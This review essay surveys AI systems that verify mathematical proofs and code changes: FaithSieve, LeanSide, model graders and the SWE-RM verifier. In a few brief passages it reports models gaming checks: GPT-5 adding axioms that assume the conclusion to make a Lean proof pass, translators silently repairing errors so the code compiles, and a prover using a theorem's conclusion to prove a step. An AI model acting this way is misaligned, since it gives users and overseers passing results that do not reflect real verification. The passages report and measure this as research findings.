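In *FaithSieve*, Ziyu Wang and colleagues present a system that reads a problem and a numbered proof in prose, and returns either "correct" or the number of the first incorrect step. Unlike the LeanPRM verifier, it runs Lean while it judges, on a few small claims taken from the proof.

### How a valid Lean proof can mislead

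Take this argument about a real number x:

x > 2, so x² > 5, so x² > 3.

If the three statements are labelled a, b and c, the step from a to b is wrong, since 2.1² is only 4.41, while the step from b to c is fine. If a system translates only a and c, a prover will correctly show in Lean that a implies c without using b, so the error goes unnoticed. To expose it, the system has to test the claim that a implies b.

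This is because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, as Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* Their example is Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid argues by contradiction and cuts a piece off the side he supposes to be longer. A much shorter Lean proof lays the triangle on its own mirror image. Lean accepts this proof even though it contains none of Euclid's steps, and would accept it even if Euclid had made a mistake.

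Lean can also mislead when the translation of a step makes a different claim from the step. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had models translate English logic problems into Lean and prove the conclusions. In one conclusion, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a model judge missed the change. Such cases were infrequent when a model wrote the translation and proof together. But when GPT-5 had to prove a translation fixed in advance, it sometimes added axioms, and 59 of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues classified assumed the conclusion. Comparing the code before and after the proof attempt reveals an added axiom but not a mistranslated premise.

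### What translators do with a flawed proof

A line-by-line translation of the whole proof would avoid both problems if translators preserved mistakes. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested seven translators on proofs from two problem sets, miniF2F and MATH-500. They made one small change to each proof, such as a different number, a reversed symbol or a deleted justification. A faithful translation keeps the change, even if Lean then rejects the result. When one edit turned "rewrite 4 as 2²" into "rewrite 4 as 5²", ProofBridge, a model built to translate proofs, still wrote 4 = 2² in Lean.

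The table gives the results for changed numbers on MATH-500, in percent.

| Translator | Kept a change in the proof | Kept a change in the statement | Compiled, original text | Compiled, number changed in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 5.2 | 62.4 | 39.8 | 35.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 2.9 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 6.4 | 48.1 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
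| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 6.6 | 44.6 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3 | 14.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| ProofBridge | 41.4 | 57.4 | 33.2 | 33.9 |
| ProofFlow | 24.4 | 49.3 | 27.4 | 19.6 |

The two "kept" columns cover only outputs in which a model judge could find the number. About a quarter of Gemini's translations of changed proofs met this condition. In many of the others, an automatic tactic finished the proof without the number appearing in it.

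All seven translators followed changes in the statement more often than changes in the proof. They seem to write whatever proof fits the statement, silently correcting the informal proof where it doesn't fit. As a result, Gemini's translations compiled as often with a wrong number in the proof as without one, so compilation would be nearly useless as a test of the informal proof. Goedel-Prover's compilation rate fell sharply, but on miniF2F it rose from 9.8% to 13.3%, so the fall probably doesn't mean the model detects errors.

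The prompt asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repair. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding a model for preserving errors might help.

When a justification was deleted, most translators supplied one. On miniF2F, ProofBridge left the gap open in only 13.6% of the outputs the judge could classify. Supplying a missing justification seems a less serious failure, since a claim can be true without its justification, and Mao and colleagues point out that a formal proof has to fill gaps that prose leaves open.

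Across five wordings of the miniF2F proofs, the share that Gemini translated fully correctly ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%. Most of the variation in correctness was chance, so unusual wording did less harm than one might infer from this range. For ProofBridge, two attempts at the same text differed in correctness 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for attempts at two different wordings.

### How FaithSieve turns a proof into small claims

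A model first splits each numbered step into smaller ones. It is instructed to leave errors uncorrected and to keep decisive words such as "only" and "unique". Two experts audited 50 proofs and concluded that the splitting had preserved the first error in 43 of them, so some errors disappear or move before Lean runs.

The system then treats each small step as a change to a state, which consists of the facts available so far and the current goal. A step may add a fact, divide the problem into cases, or replace the goal with one that implies it. The olympiad proofs have about 16 small steps on average.

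Checking every step would take too long, so a model ranks the steps by how suspicious they look and searches for the earliest plausible error. It selects about a third of the steps, or five per proof. In an audit that included 25 incorrect proofs, the selected steps included the first error in 23 of them. A model then reviews each selected step in prose, along with up to six steps before it.

For each selected step, the system writes out the claim to check. In the example above, the claim would be that x > 2 implies x² > 5. A fact that the step introduces can't serve as a premise until it has passed its own check. Claims that contain only numbers, such as 1² + 2² = 7, go to a simple arithmetic checker, and the others go to Lean.

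### The faithfulness filter

Before Lean tries to prove a claim, a model scores how well the Lean version preserves it. With the notation shortened, the score is

S = √(P × C) × H

P is the average score for the premises in the prose, and C is the average for the parts of the conclusion. Each premise or part gets a score from 0 (missing or wrong) to 1 (same meaning). H averages five further scores for whether the Lean version checks the same step, uses the same objects, keeps the direction of the reasoning, keeps assumptions and conclusions in their places, and makes a nontrivial mathematical claim.

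Suppose the claim is that x > 0 and x² = 4 imply x = 2, and the Lean version omits x > 0. One of the two premises is missing, so P is 0.5, while C is 1. If H is 0.9, the score is √0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.64. The omission matters because −2 also satisfies x² = 4, so Lean could refute its version of the step even though the original is correct. If the conclusion were entirely wrong, C and the score would be 0, however well the premises matched.

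The direction, the roles and the conclusion must also pass separately. If a statement fails, a model revises it using the filter's report. If the statement keeps failing, the result is inconclusive.

Two experts judged whether 135 Lean statements were faithful, without seeing the filter's verdicts. The filter accepted 105 of the 115 they judged faithful, but also 13 of the 20 they judged unfaithful. With only 20 unfaithful statements, the true rate of wrong acceptance could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The filter agreed with the experts on 112 statements, fewer than the 115 it would have matched by accepting every statement.

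Six of the 13 bad statements were trivial, five had a weakened conclusion, and five had added or strengthened assumptions, with some overlap. The formula partly explains the added assumptions, because P averages over the premises in the prose. An assumption that appears only in the Lean version has no term of its own in that average and can lower the score only indirectly.

### Proving a claim or refuting it

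If the earlier review found a step probably correct, the prover tries to prove the claim. If the step looked wrong, the prover tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. It has ten minutes, and a timeout counts as inconclusive. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such step, a model decides based on all the evidence.

In one case, a proof reached the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean proved that a can't be 4/3. The explanation in *FaithSieve* mistakenly gives the correct value as 4/5. It is 8/5, because adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48. This error doesn't affect the Lean proof, which only rules out 4/3.

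A negation proved in this form counts against a step only if the step's assumptions are consistent. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, discuss a proof that there is no largest prime. The proof starts from the assumption that N is the largest prime and defines M as one more than the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime and larger than N, which contradicts the assumption. They count "M is prime" as an error because M need not be prime. For example, if N is 5, M is 121, or 11².

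But the step does follow from the supposition. If M were composite, it would have a smaller prime factor, which by supposition is at most N, and no prime up to N divides M. A checker that drops the supposition would therefore refute a valid step. A checker that keeps it could also refute the step, because M is larger than N and, under the supposition, no number larger than N is prime. Lean can prove both a claim and its negation from contradictory assumptions. Requiring a counterexample would solve this, because a counterexample has to satisfy all the assumptions, which is impossible here.

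Mao and colleagues use both kinds of refutation in geometry, which FaithSieve's datasets don't cover. In an AI-written proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, Lean disproved a sentence stating that a certain angle was a right angle. Their system translates every sentence of a proof in order, but it relies on an expert or a model to confirm that each translation is faithful.

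### What the system gets right

Wang and colleagues built two datasets. ProofLoc-Olympiad has 350 problems in algebra and number theory, and ProofLoc-University has 200 from textbooks in six subjects. GPT-4o wrote the proofs and was never asked to make mistakes. Mathematics PhD students then marked the first error in each. The baseline, direct judging, gives a model a proof with numbered steps and asks it to name the first incorrect one. FaithSieve and the baseline both used GPT-5.4.

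| Outcome | Olympiad, direct | Olympiad, FaithSieve | University, direct | University, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 253 (72.3%) | 285 (81.4%) | 150 (75.0%) | 169 (84.5%) |
| Incorrect proof rejected at the wrong step | 56 | 43 | 24 | 16 |
| Correct proof rejected | 33 | 14 | 22 | 9 |
| Incorrect proof accepted | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

FaithSieve accepted as many incorrect proofs as direct judging did on the olympiad set, and two more on the university set. Of the 32 additional proofs it got fully right on the olympiad set, 19 were correct proofs that direct judging had rejected, and 13 were incorrect proofs in which FaithSieve, unlike direct judging, named the right step. This pattern is to be expected, since Lean is better at confirming correct work than at exposing errors.

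The baseline is rather weak. It was told to answer only "correct" or a step number, and in the university experiment it could write at most 64 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. A majority vote over five such judgments reached 76.0% on the university set, as did a setup with two critics and an adjudicator. GPT-5.4 allowed to reason at length would be a fairer comparison. The errors also come from GPT-4o, a much older model, and current models' errors may be harder to find.

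The results also vary by subject. FaithSieve was fully right on all 40 linear algebra proofs but on only 18 of the 30 convex analysis proofs, where direct judging was fully right on 15.

### Which parts matter

The developers removed parts of the system and measured how often it was still fully right on the olympiad set, using both GPT-5.4 and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
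|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Direct judging | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small steps, no formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Formal checks, no small steps | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Faithfulness filter off or loosened | 70.9% | 70.9% |

With GPT-5.4, splitting the proof into small steps scored about one point higher than judging it directly, and the formal checks added another eight. Some of that eight-point gain may come from the arithmetic checker, which the version with only small steps also lacked. With Qwen3.5-9B, splitting the proof added 17 points and the formal checks only three. The smaller model evidently had trouble reading long proofs, and splitting them fixed most of that.

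GPT-5.4 did much worse with formal checks on the original, larger steps than it did when judging directly. One numbered step often contains several inferences, so this result supports the argument about a, b and c.

Without the filter, GPT-5.4 also did slightly worse than direct judging. That gap is only five proofs and could be chance, but the drop of 37 proofs from the full system is too large to be chance. The drop is surprising because the filter lets through so many unfaithful statements. Possible explanations are that the filter's reports lead to better translations, or that the version without the filter also relaxed a second threshold, on confidence in the translation, and so let in other weak evidence.

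Splitting a proof into parts can also help without Lean, including on harder mathematics. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in prose. A model then checks each module separately. On the olympiad-level proofs of *Hard2Verify*, with eight runs per proof, this method found about as many errors as direct judging and wrongly flagged 28% fewer sound steps. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 known errors, a single run found 66% of the errors, against 54% for direct judging, with nearly the same precision. The difference is only about three errors, but Mathlib may lack the definitions needed to check these proofs in Lean.

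### Whether the gain survives equal spending

In a test on 50 problems with GPT-5.4, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as direct judging. The obvious objection is that a model could do as well by using those tokens for more reading.

Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on 200 examples from BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of worked solutions to arithmetic, object-tracking and bracket-matching puzzles.

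| Method | Tokens relative to FaithSieve | Fully right |
|---|---|---|
| FaithSieve | 100% | 61.0% |
| One direct judgment | 0.4% | 51.6% |
| Majority of 241 direct judgments | 100% | 51.0% |
| Panel of separate reviewers | 124% | 52.0% |
| Small steps, debated in prose | 83% | 55.5% |

Voting didn't help because the model repeated its mistakes. On 90 of the 200 examples, it gave the same answer all 241 times. The best alternative split the solution into small steps and had models attack and defend each suspected error. FaithSieve beat it by 5.5 points, or 11 examples, which suggests an advantage but isn't decisive with a sample this small.

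A trained verifier, the public process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, did slightly better than that alternative, scoring 56.5% on the same examples. It also only has to score each step. On the university proofs, however, it scored only 47.5%, compared with 61.0% for Qwen3.5-9B judging directly and 69.5% for FaithSieve using Qwen3.5-9B.

The gain therefore persists with equal computation in the one setting tested, a small model on short puzzles. Even in that test, the developers had switched off the model's extended reasoning, which is probably the most natural way to use extra tokens. They ran no equal-computation test with GPT-5.4 or on either set of proofs, so extra computation could still explain much of the gain in the main results.

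## LeanSide, whose Lean-backed verdicts on students' proofs were compared with expert marking

LeanPRM and FaithSieve judge proofs that language models wrote. Students' proofs are messier, because students leave things unstated, change direction and submit work they know is unfinished. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks such proofs in Lean and returns the result as plain-language feedback. They deployed it in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course, and experts marked some of the same proofs.

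### Translating the claim and leaving the proof to a prover

LeanSide's predecessor, *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), depended more on accurate translation. GPT-4o mini turned each sentence of a proof into a Lean tactic, and if Lean reported any error other than an unfinished goal, the system judged the student's step wrong. On simple proofs about whole-number arithmetic, with a reference solution in the prompt, the model translated 57% of steps correctly but only 18% of correct proofs in full. The scoring was strict, since each tactic had to match the expected one or leave the proof in the same state. Even so, a Lean error in such a system is weak evidence of a student's mistake. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they evaluated the feedback only on successfully translated proofs.

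LeanSide translates only the claim in each step into Lean and leaves the proof to a separate prover. A model splits the student's text into small units, resolves ambiguous references, and separates assertions from declarations such as "let x be a vector". Another model writes each assertion as a Lean lemma with `sorry` in place of the proof. The lemma may assume anything the problem gives or the student has declared. The prover then tries to prove each lemma, using Lean's error messages to retry when it fails. If it proves them all, the system tries to assemble them into a proof of the whole theorem, and marks the student's proof incomplete if it can't.

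The student sees each step beside the system's interpretation of it, translated back from Lean, with a green mark if Lean has proved the step. The model that writes this feedback isn't given the student's proof, so it can't replace Lean's verdict with its own.

A green mark means that the claim is provable, but the student's reasons may not support it. One student learned from the comments in the Lean code that a verified step held only because both sides were zero. For another student, the prover had used the theorem's conclusion to prove an intermediate step.

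### How often the verdicts matched the experts'

The class used LeanSide on 14 questions over 13 weeks. Twenty-three students also each attended a two-hour session where they wrote, submitted and revised proofs. They submitted 137 proofs, counting revisions. Two researchers who knew the course marked these against its rubrics, and the instructor settled disagreements.

The experts judged 56 proofs correct, 57 to contain an error, and 24 to be incomplete but otherwise right. LeanSide rejected 27% of the correct proofs, marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Guo and colleagues report that it rarely passed a bad proof. Even if it never did, its overall agreement with the experts would be 122 out of 137, or 89%, compared with 59% for rejecting every proof.

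The 27% figure is rough. Some students resubmitted a proof unchanged after LeanSide rejected it, so the same failure could count twice. The two researchers also marked only six participants' sessions independently, and there is no published rate of agreement between them.

Individual steps give a larger sample. The experts left out four that were too ambiguous to judge.

| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
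|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Unfaithful translation | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |
| Faithful translation, right verdict | 980 | 94 |
| Faithful translation, wrong verdict | 40 | 1 |

LeanSide therefore rejected about 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. That looks small, but a single false rejection is enough to fail a proof. If the rate is r and a correct proof has k steps, the chance of at least one false rejection is

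1 − (1 − r)^k

provided the errors are independent. The average submission had about 8.5 steps, which gives 29%. The observed figure was 20%, perhaps because the false rejections clustered in a few proofs.

### Why correct steps failed

Many of the false rejections came from the prover. LeanSide must respond quickly, so it uses fast models and compensates for their weaker reasoning with a library of small lemmas prepared for each question. The researchers built this library around the expected solutions and tested it on full-mark answers from past exams. A student who used an unusual approach, or who wrote down a true fact that no solution needed, could require a lemma missing from the library. A stronger prover would probably fix many of these cases.

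Other steps failed in translation because students left out what a human reader would assume. In a problem about the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into three others, a student might write P = UΣV without saying that U, Σ and V are matrices, since anyone taking the course knows this. The translator could declare them as real numbers, and the prover then could not prove the step. Guo and colleagues count these cases as wrong verdicts on faithful translations, though they note that one could equally call the translations unfaithful. The 2% in the table may therefore be slightly low.

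The level of detail Lean requires also caused trouble. A claim that students regard as obvious can need a long argument in Lean, and if the prover gets stuck partway through, the error message concerns a small technical obligation that the student never thought about. This made even correct rejections hard to use. The experts found that only 61 of 97 step-level error messages identified the mistake as a human collaborator would.

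### Wrong steps that the translator repaired

Incorrect steps were much more likely than correct ones to be translated unfaithfully. In 12 cases the translator fixed the student's mistake. Suppose a student means to write tr(PᵀP), the sum of the squared entries of P, but leaves out the transpose. If P isn't square, PP is undefined and the Lean statement won't compile. The translator keeps revising until it does compile, and the easiest revision is to put the transpose back. The need to compile therefore gives the translator an incentive to remove errors it was instructed to preserve.

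The step-level accuracy figures leave out unfaithful translations, so these repairs don't count as false positives. If Lean verified all 12 repaired claims, 13 of the 117 incorrect steps, or 11%, got a green mark. LeanSide's low false positive rate therefore depends on someone noticing when the translation has changed the student's claim.

Students often noticed the system's repairs. In 11 revisions, they found their own mistake by comparing what they had written with the corrected version. Gui and colleagues' experiments suggest that silent repair makes a translator nearly useless as an automatic test of a proof. It does less harm when the proof's author can see the repair.

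### How students responded to wrong feedback

Students judged whether each translation matched what they meant and whether each verdict was right. They agreed with the experts on 87% of faithful translations and 83% of unfaithful ones. They correctly identified 91% of accurate feedback and 99% of inaccurate feedback.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers prompted students to check. Without prompting, students looked first at steps with error messages and paid less attention to green ones. They missed an unfaithful translation three times, and each time the next revision was unproductive. LeanSide requires students to confirm every translation before they hand in an assignment, but most did this only at the end, when an early mistranslation could already have caused errors in later steps.

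When students believed that a rejection was wrong, they resubmitted the same text, added detail to help the prover, or stopped there. One said it was much easier to be sure about a single step than about a whole proof, so an error message on a step they were sure of had to be the system's fault. Resubmitting sometimes worked because the models that supply statements and proofs to Lean's deterministic kernel are not themselves deterministic. One student's partial proof first produced a complaint about a "conjugate transpose", which made no sense in a course that used only real numbers, and then produced a useful hint on the second run.

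Wrong feedback did more harm to students who knew less. Some wrote down a true but irrelevant textbook fact, saw that LeanSide hadn't verified it, and concluded that it was false. Of the 87 revisions, 52 made progress, 25 left the student stuck or were unproductive, and 11 were attempts to get past a suspected system error (the published counts add up to 88). The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether students would have done better with an ordinary chatbot. In one case, Guo and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same flawed answer, and it explained the problem at a more helpful level than Lean's error message did.

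### How often plain model judges agree with human graders

A language model can also grade a proof without Lean. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested three inexpensive open models on the 1,000 human-graded olympiad proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Each model read the problem, a reference solution and the proof, then gave a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Scores of 6 and 7 counted as passes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

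| Judge | Agreement with humans | Good proofs failed | Bad proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 5% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 19% | 10% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 9% | 16% |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 22% | 7% |
| Fail everything | 65.9% | 100% | 0% |

Using a more expensive model didn't improve pass-or-fail decisions. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human graders 85.5% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed 87.5% of the time and cost about a hundredth as much per proof.

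Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed under the strictest rule. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the graders had given 32 of these 45 failed proofs a 4 or a 5, and a judge that can't give those scores has to round them to 1 or 6.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad contestants and finalists in national selection graded 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. The model judges had no reference solution. GPT-5, judging 292 of the proofs once each, matched the human label 89.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 matched it 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

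Some of GPT-5's disagreements with the human labels will be due to errors in those labels. If the graders and GPT-5 all err independently, these agreement rates imply that each grader is wrong about 5% of the time and that GPT-5 is right about 94% of the time. Both estimates are probably too favorable, because most disagreements between graders arose when one overlooked an error, and both graders and the model can miss a subtle error. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that three of the four models they compared were worst at judging their own proofs, which is a concern when a model scores its own output during training.

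LeanSide's agreement with the experts, at most 89%, is close to these figures, but the rates can't be ranked directly. LeanSide judged students' drafts on 14 questions, using lemmas prepared for each question, and the experts applied a course rubric. The other judges graded finished proofs that models wrote for olympiad problems, under different grading rules and with different proportions of correct proofs. A fair comparison would have a strong model grade the same 137 student proofs with the same rubrics, but nobody has published one.

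### Valid steps that a grader would not accept

Several of these disagreements aren't about whether the mathematics is true. One LeanSide question asks for a proof that if a symmetric matrix A satisfies xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every vector x, then every diagonal entry of A is at least 0. The expected proof takes x to be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, which makes xᵀAx the i-th diagonal entry. Suppose a student writes only "by the assumption on A, its diagonal entries are at least 0". The claim is true and Lean can prove it, but the student has left out the one idea that the exercise tests.

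LeanSide looks for gaps in a student's proof by counting lemmas. Some lemmas in its library correspond to items in the marking rubric. If the prover uses more than one of these for a single step, the step stays green but carries a warning about a large jump. If assembling the whole proof takes more than two, LeanSide calls the proof incomplete even though Lean has proved the theorem. The count is a reasonable proxy for how much the student left out, but it reflects the route the prover found, which may differ from the student's. People also had to decide which lemmas corresponded to rubric items, and Lean can't check that decision.

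Language models grading on their own often apply a rubric differently from the people who teach the course. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graders chose among several rubric levels, so agreement was harder to reach than with pass-or-fail marks.

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed | Graduate assistant and model agreed |
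|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% |
| E | 93% | 33% |
| All | 87% | 67% |

On parts C and D, the model's marks were nearly as close to the graduate assistants' marks as the undergraduate assistants' were. The large gaps were on B and E, where the human graders almost always agreed. The model often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. o3-mini is an old model, but a newer one would also need to know the course's conventions.

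Telling a model about the course can help it assess a proof. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, tested models on two proofs that infinitely many multiples of 6 are sums of two primes. In the elementary proof, every prime above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, so at least one of these two groups of primes is infinite. Adding 5 to each prime in the first group, or 7 to each in the second, gives infinitely many multiples of 6. The other proof cites Dirichlet's theorem, a deep result which implies that both groups are infinite. If Lean's library included that theorem, nothing in the proof would cause Lean to reject it. But the prompt said the problem came from an early course in elementary number theory, where citing Dirichlet's theorem defeats the purpose of the exercise.

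o4-mini and GPT-5 approved the elementary proof and objected to the use of Dirichlet's theorem in the other. GPT-4.1 rejected both proofs, and wrongly denied that a prime with remainder 1 when divided by 6 plus a prime with remainder 5 is always a multiple of 6. Lean would have caught that error, but it can't check whether a proof should use Dirichlet's theorem.

Human graders don't share a single standard of rigour either. Gohr and colleagues found that two experts marking 65 undergraduate answers from 0 to 5 gave the same mark only 32% of the time and were within one point of each other 72% of the time. A model's standard can also shift unintentionally. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher, out of 7, than Gemini 3.1 did with the same rubrics. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), all five models gave strong proofs lower grades when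 they could see notes about rigour they had saved from earlier sessions.

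## SWE-RM, a verifier of code changes trained on test results

Labels for code are easier to collect than expert marks for proofs, because a test suite can grade thousands of attempts without a person. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses test results to train a verifier of code changes, much as LeanPRM uses results from Lean to train a verifier of proofs. Once trained, SWE-RM scores an attempt by reading it, without running any code.

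### How the verifier learns from tests

The training data come from coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands. An agent gets an issue from a software project, such as a bug report, and works on it for up to 100 rounds. The attempt is labeled positive if the resulting code passes hidden tests that the original code fails, and negative otherwise.

Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 and two Qwen3-Coder models, and about 100,000 of the attempts were usable. They dropped every issue that no attempt had solved, because its tests were probably unfair or its description too vague. *The Verification Horizon* supports this choice, since it found far more low-quality tasks among the issues that a Qwen model never solved than among those it usually solved. But the filter only helps with tests that are too strict, because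 an issue whose tests accept wrong code will have plenty of passing attempts and stay in the data.

The verifier reads the full transcript of an attempt, including every command and its output, and then the final code change, called a patch. The prompt asks whether the assistant resolved the request, and training teaches the model to answer YES or NO. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

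s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Transcripts can be so long that a version of SWE-RM limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of attempts. A version that could read 256,000 tokens scored them all.

*SWE-World* (2026) describes a variant that also reads the tests and writes a simulated test report before its verdict. A developer can check the report for mistakes, which is impossible when the verifier outputs only YES.

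### What AUC and calibration error measure

Researchers usually evaluate such a verifier by having it pick the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had screened for fairness. Having SWE-RM pick among 32 attempts raised the share of solved issues from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The better of two methods that pick by running extra tests reached 54.6% and 67.6% for the same two models.

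Picking depends only on which attempt gets the highest score. Two other measures use all the scores.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random passing attempt scores higher than a random failing one. Suppose three passing attempts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failing attempts score 0.7 and 0.3. The passing attempt scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

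Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores depart from the actual pass rate. It sorts the attempts into ten bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that passed, and averages these gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts score 0.9 and 70% of them pass, while the other 40 score 0.2 and 30% of them pass. The ECE is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16

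A verifier can have a good AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged but usually worsens calibration. Scoring every attempt at the overall pass rate makes the ECE zero but gives an AUC of only 0.5.

### Two verifiers that picked equally well

The central finding in *SWE-RM* comes from an experiment in which Shum and colleagues used each of two early verifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning. The two verifiers were almost equally good at picking among candidate code changes.

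| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from picking the best attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Agent trained against it | improved smoothly | became unstable, then collapsed |

For example, suppose two attempts at an issue pass and two fail. One verifier gives the passing attempts 0.9 and 0.8 and the failing ones 0.2 and 0.1. Another gives the passing attempts 0.9 and 0.1 and the failing ones 0.8 and 0.7. Both give their highest score to a passing attempt, but the second scores both failures far above one of the successes. Reinforcement learning uses all four scores, so training with the second verifier would suffer.

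The experiment shows that the ability to pick among attempts is not enough, but not which other property matters. Both verifiers learned from 20,000 attempts. A's came from several agents working on several collections of issues, and two-thirds of them passed. B's all came from Claude Sonnet 4 working on one collection, and only a fifth passed. B may have failed because the attempts of the Qwen model being trained were too different from those B had learned from, which would also explain its poor AUC and ECE.

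Shum and colleagues also argue for calibration mathematically, concluding that a perfectly calibrated verifier produces, on average, the same training update as true labels would. This can't be right in general, because a verifier that gives every attempt the overall pass rate is perfectly calibrated but rewards all attempts equally, so the model learns nothing from it.

Calibration may not be necessary when the verifier is the only reward. As in JURY-RL, only differences within a group of attempts matter, and the training method divides these by the spread of the rewards. Adding 0.1 to every score or halving them all therefore doesn't affect training, though it can make the ECE much worse. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, similarly argue that scores can be off by any amount as long as the error is the same for all attempts at an issue.

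*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this too. It trained a verifier on pairs of programs, one that passed all the tests for a contest problem and one that failed. The training objective depends only on the difference between the scores the verifier gives the two programs, so the scores were never meant to be probabilities. Models trained with these scores as the only reward, apart from a rule that code with invalid syntax gets zero, still did better than models trained with the tests as the reward. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 38.6% against 37.0% for a model with 8B parameters, and 43.4% against 39.1% for one with 14B. Two existing reward models did worse than the tests, so the result depends on which verifier is used.

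AUC has a different weakness. Shum and colleagues calculate it over all 16,000 attempts together, so a verifier can score well by recognizing which issues are easy, which doesn't help it compare attempts at the same issue. On Flash's attempts, an older verifier, SWE-Gym, had an AUC of 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783. But picking attempts with SWE-Gym solved 51.2% of issues, about the same as picking at random, while picking with SWE-RM solved 62.0%. Part of this gap may be because SWE-Gym can't read long transcripts. Even so, an AUC calculated within each issue would be a better guide to how a verifier will behave in training.

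A fairly weak ranking doesn't always ruin training, either. Yao, Zeng and colleagues scored unfinished attempts against checklists that a model had written by comparing earlier passing and failing attempts. These scores agreed with the tests on only about 60–65% of pairs, but an agent trained on them still solved 51.6% of issues, while one trained on test results solved 49.7%. Their method skips groups of attempts that the judge can't tell apart, which may partly explain why training stayed stable.

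### How many labels, and in what mix

Calibration improved with more labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481 for a verifier trained on 500 attempts and 0.067 for one trained on 100,000. It didn't fall steadily in between, going from 0.158 with 2,000 attempts up to 0.232 with 5,000 and back down to 0.137 with 25,000. Some of this unevenness is probably chance variation between training runs.

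The verifier's selection of attempts improved with up to about 25,000 training labels and only slightly after that. With fewer than 5,000, more attempts to choose from could make the result worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a failing attempt with a mistakenly high score, and one of these is enough to cause a wrong selection.

Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of passing to failing attempts while keeping the total fixed. The "solved" columns give the share of issues solved by picking among 32 attempts.

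| Passing : failing | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Solved, Flash | Solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

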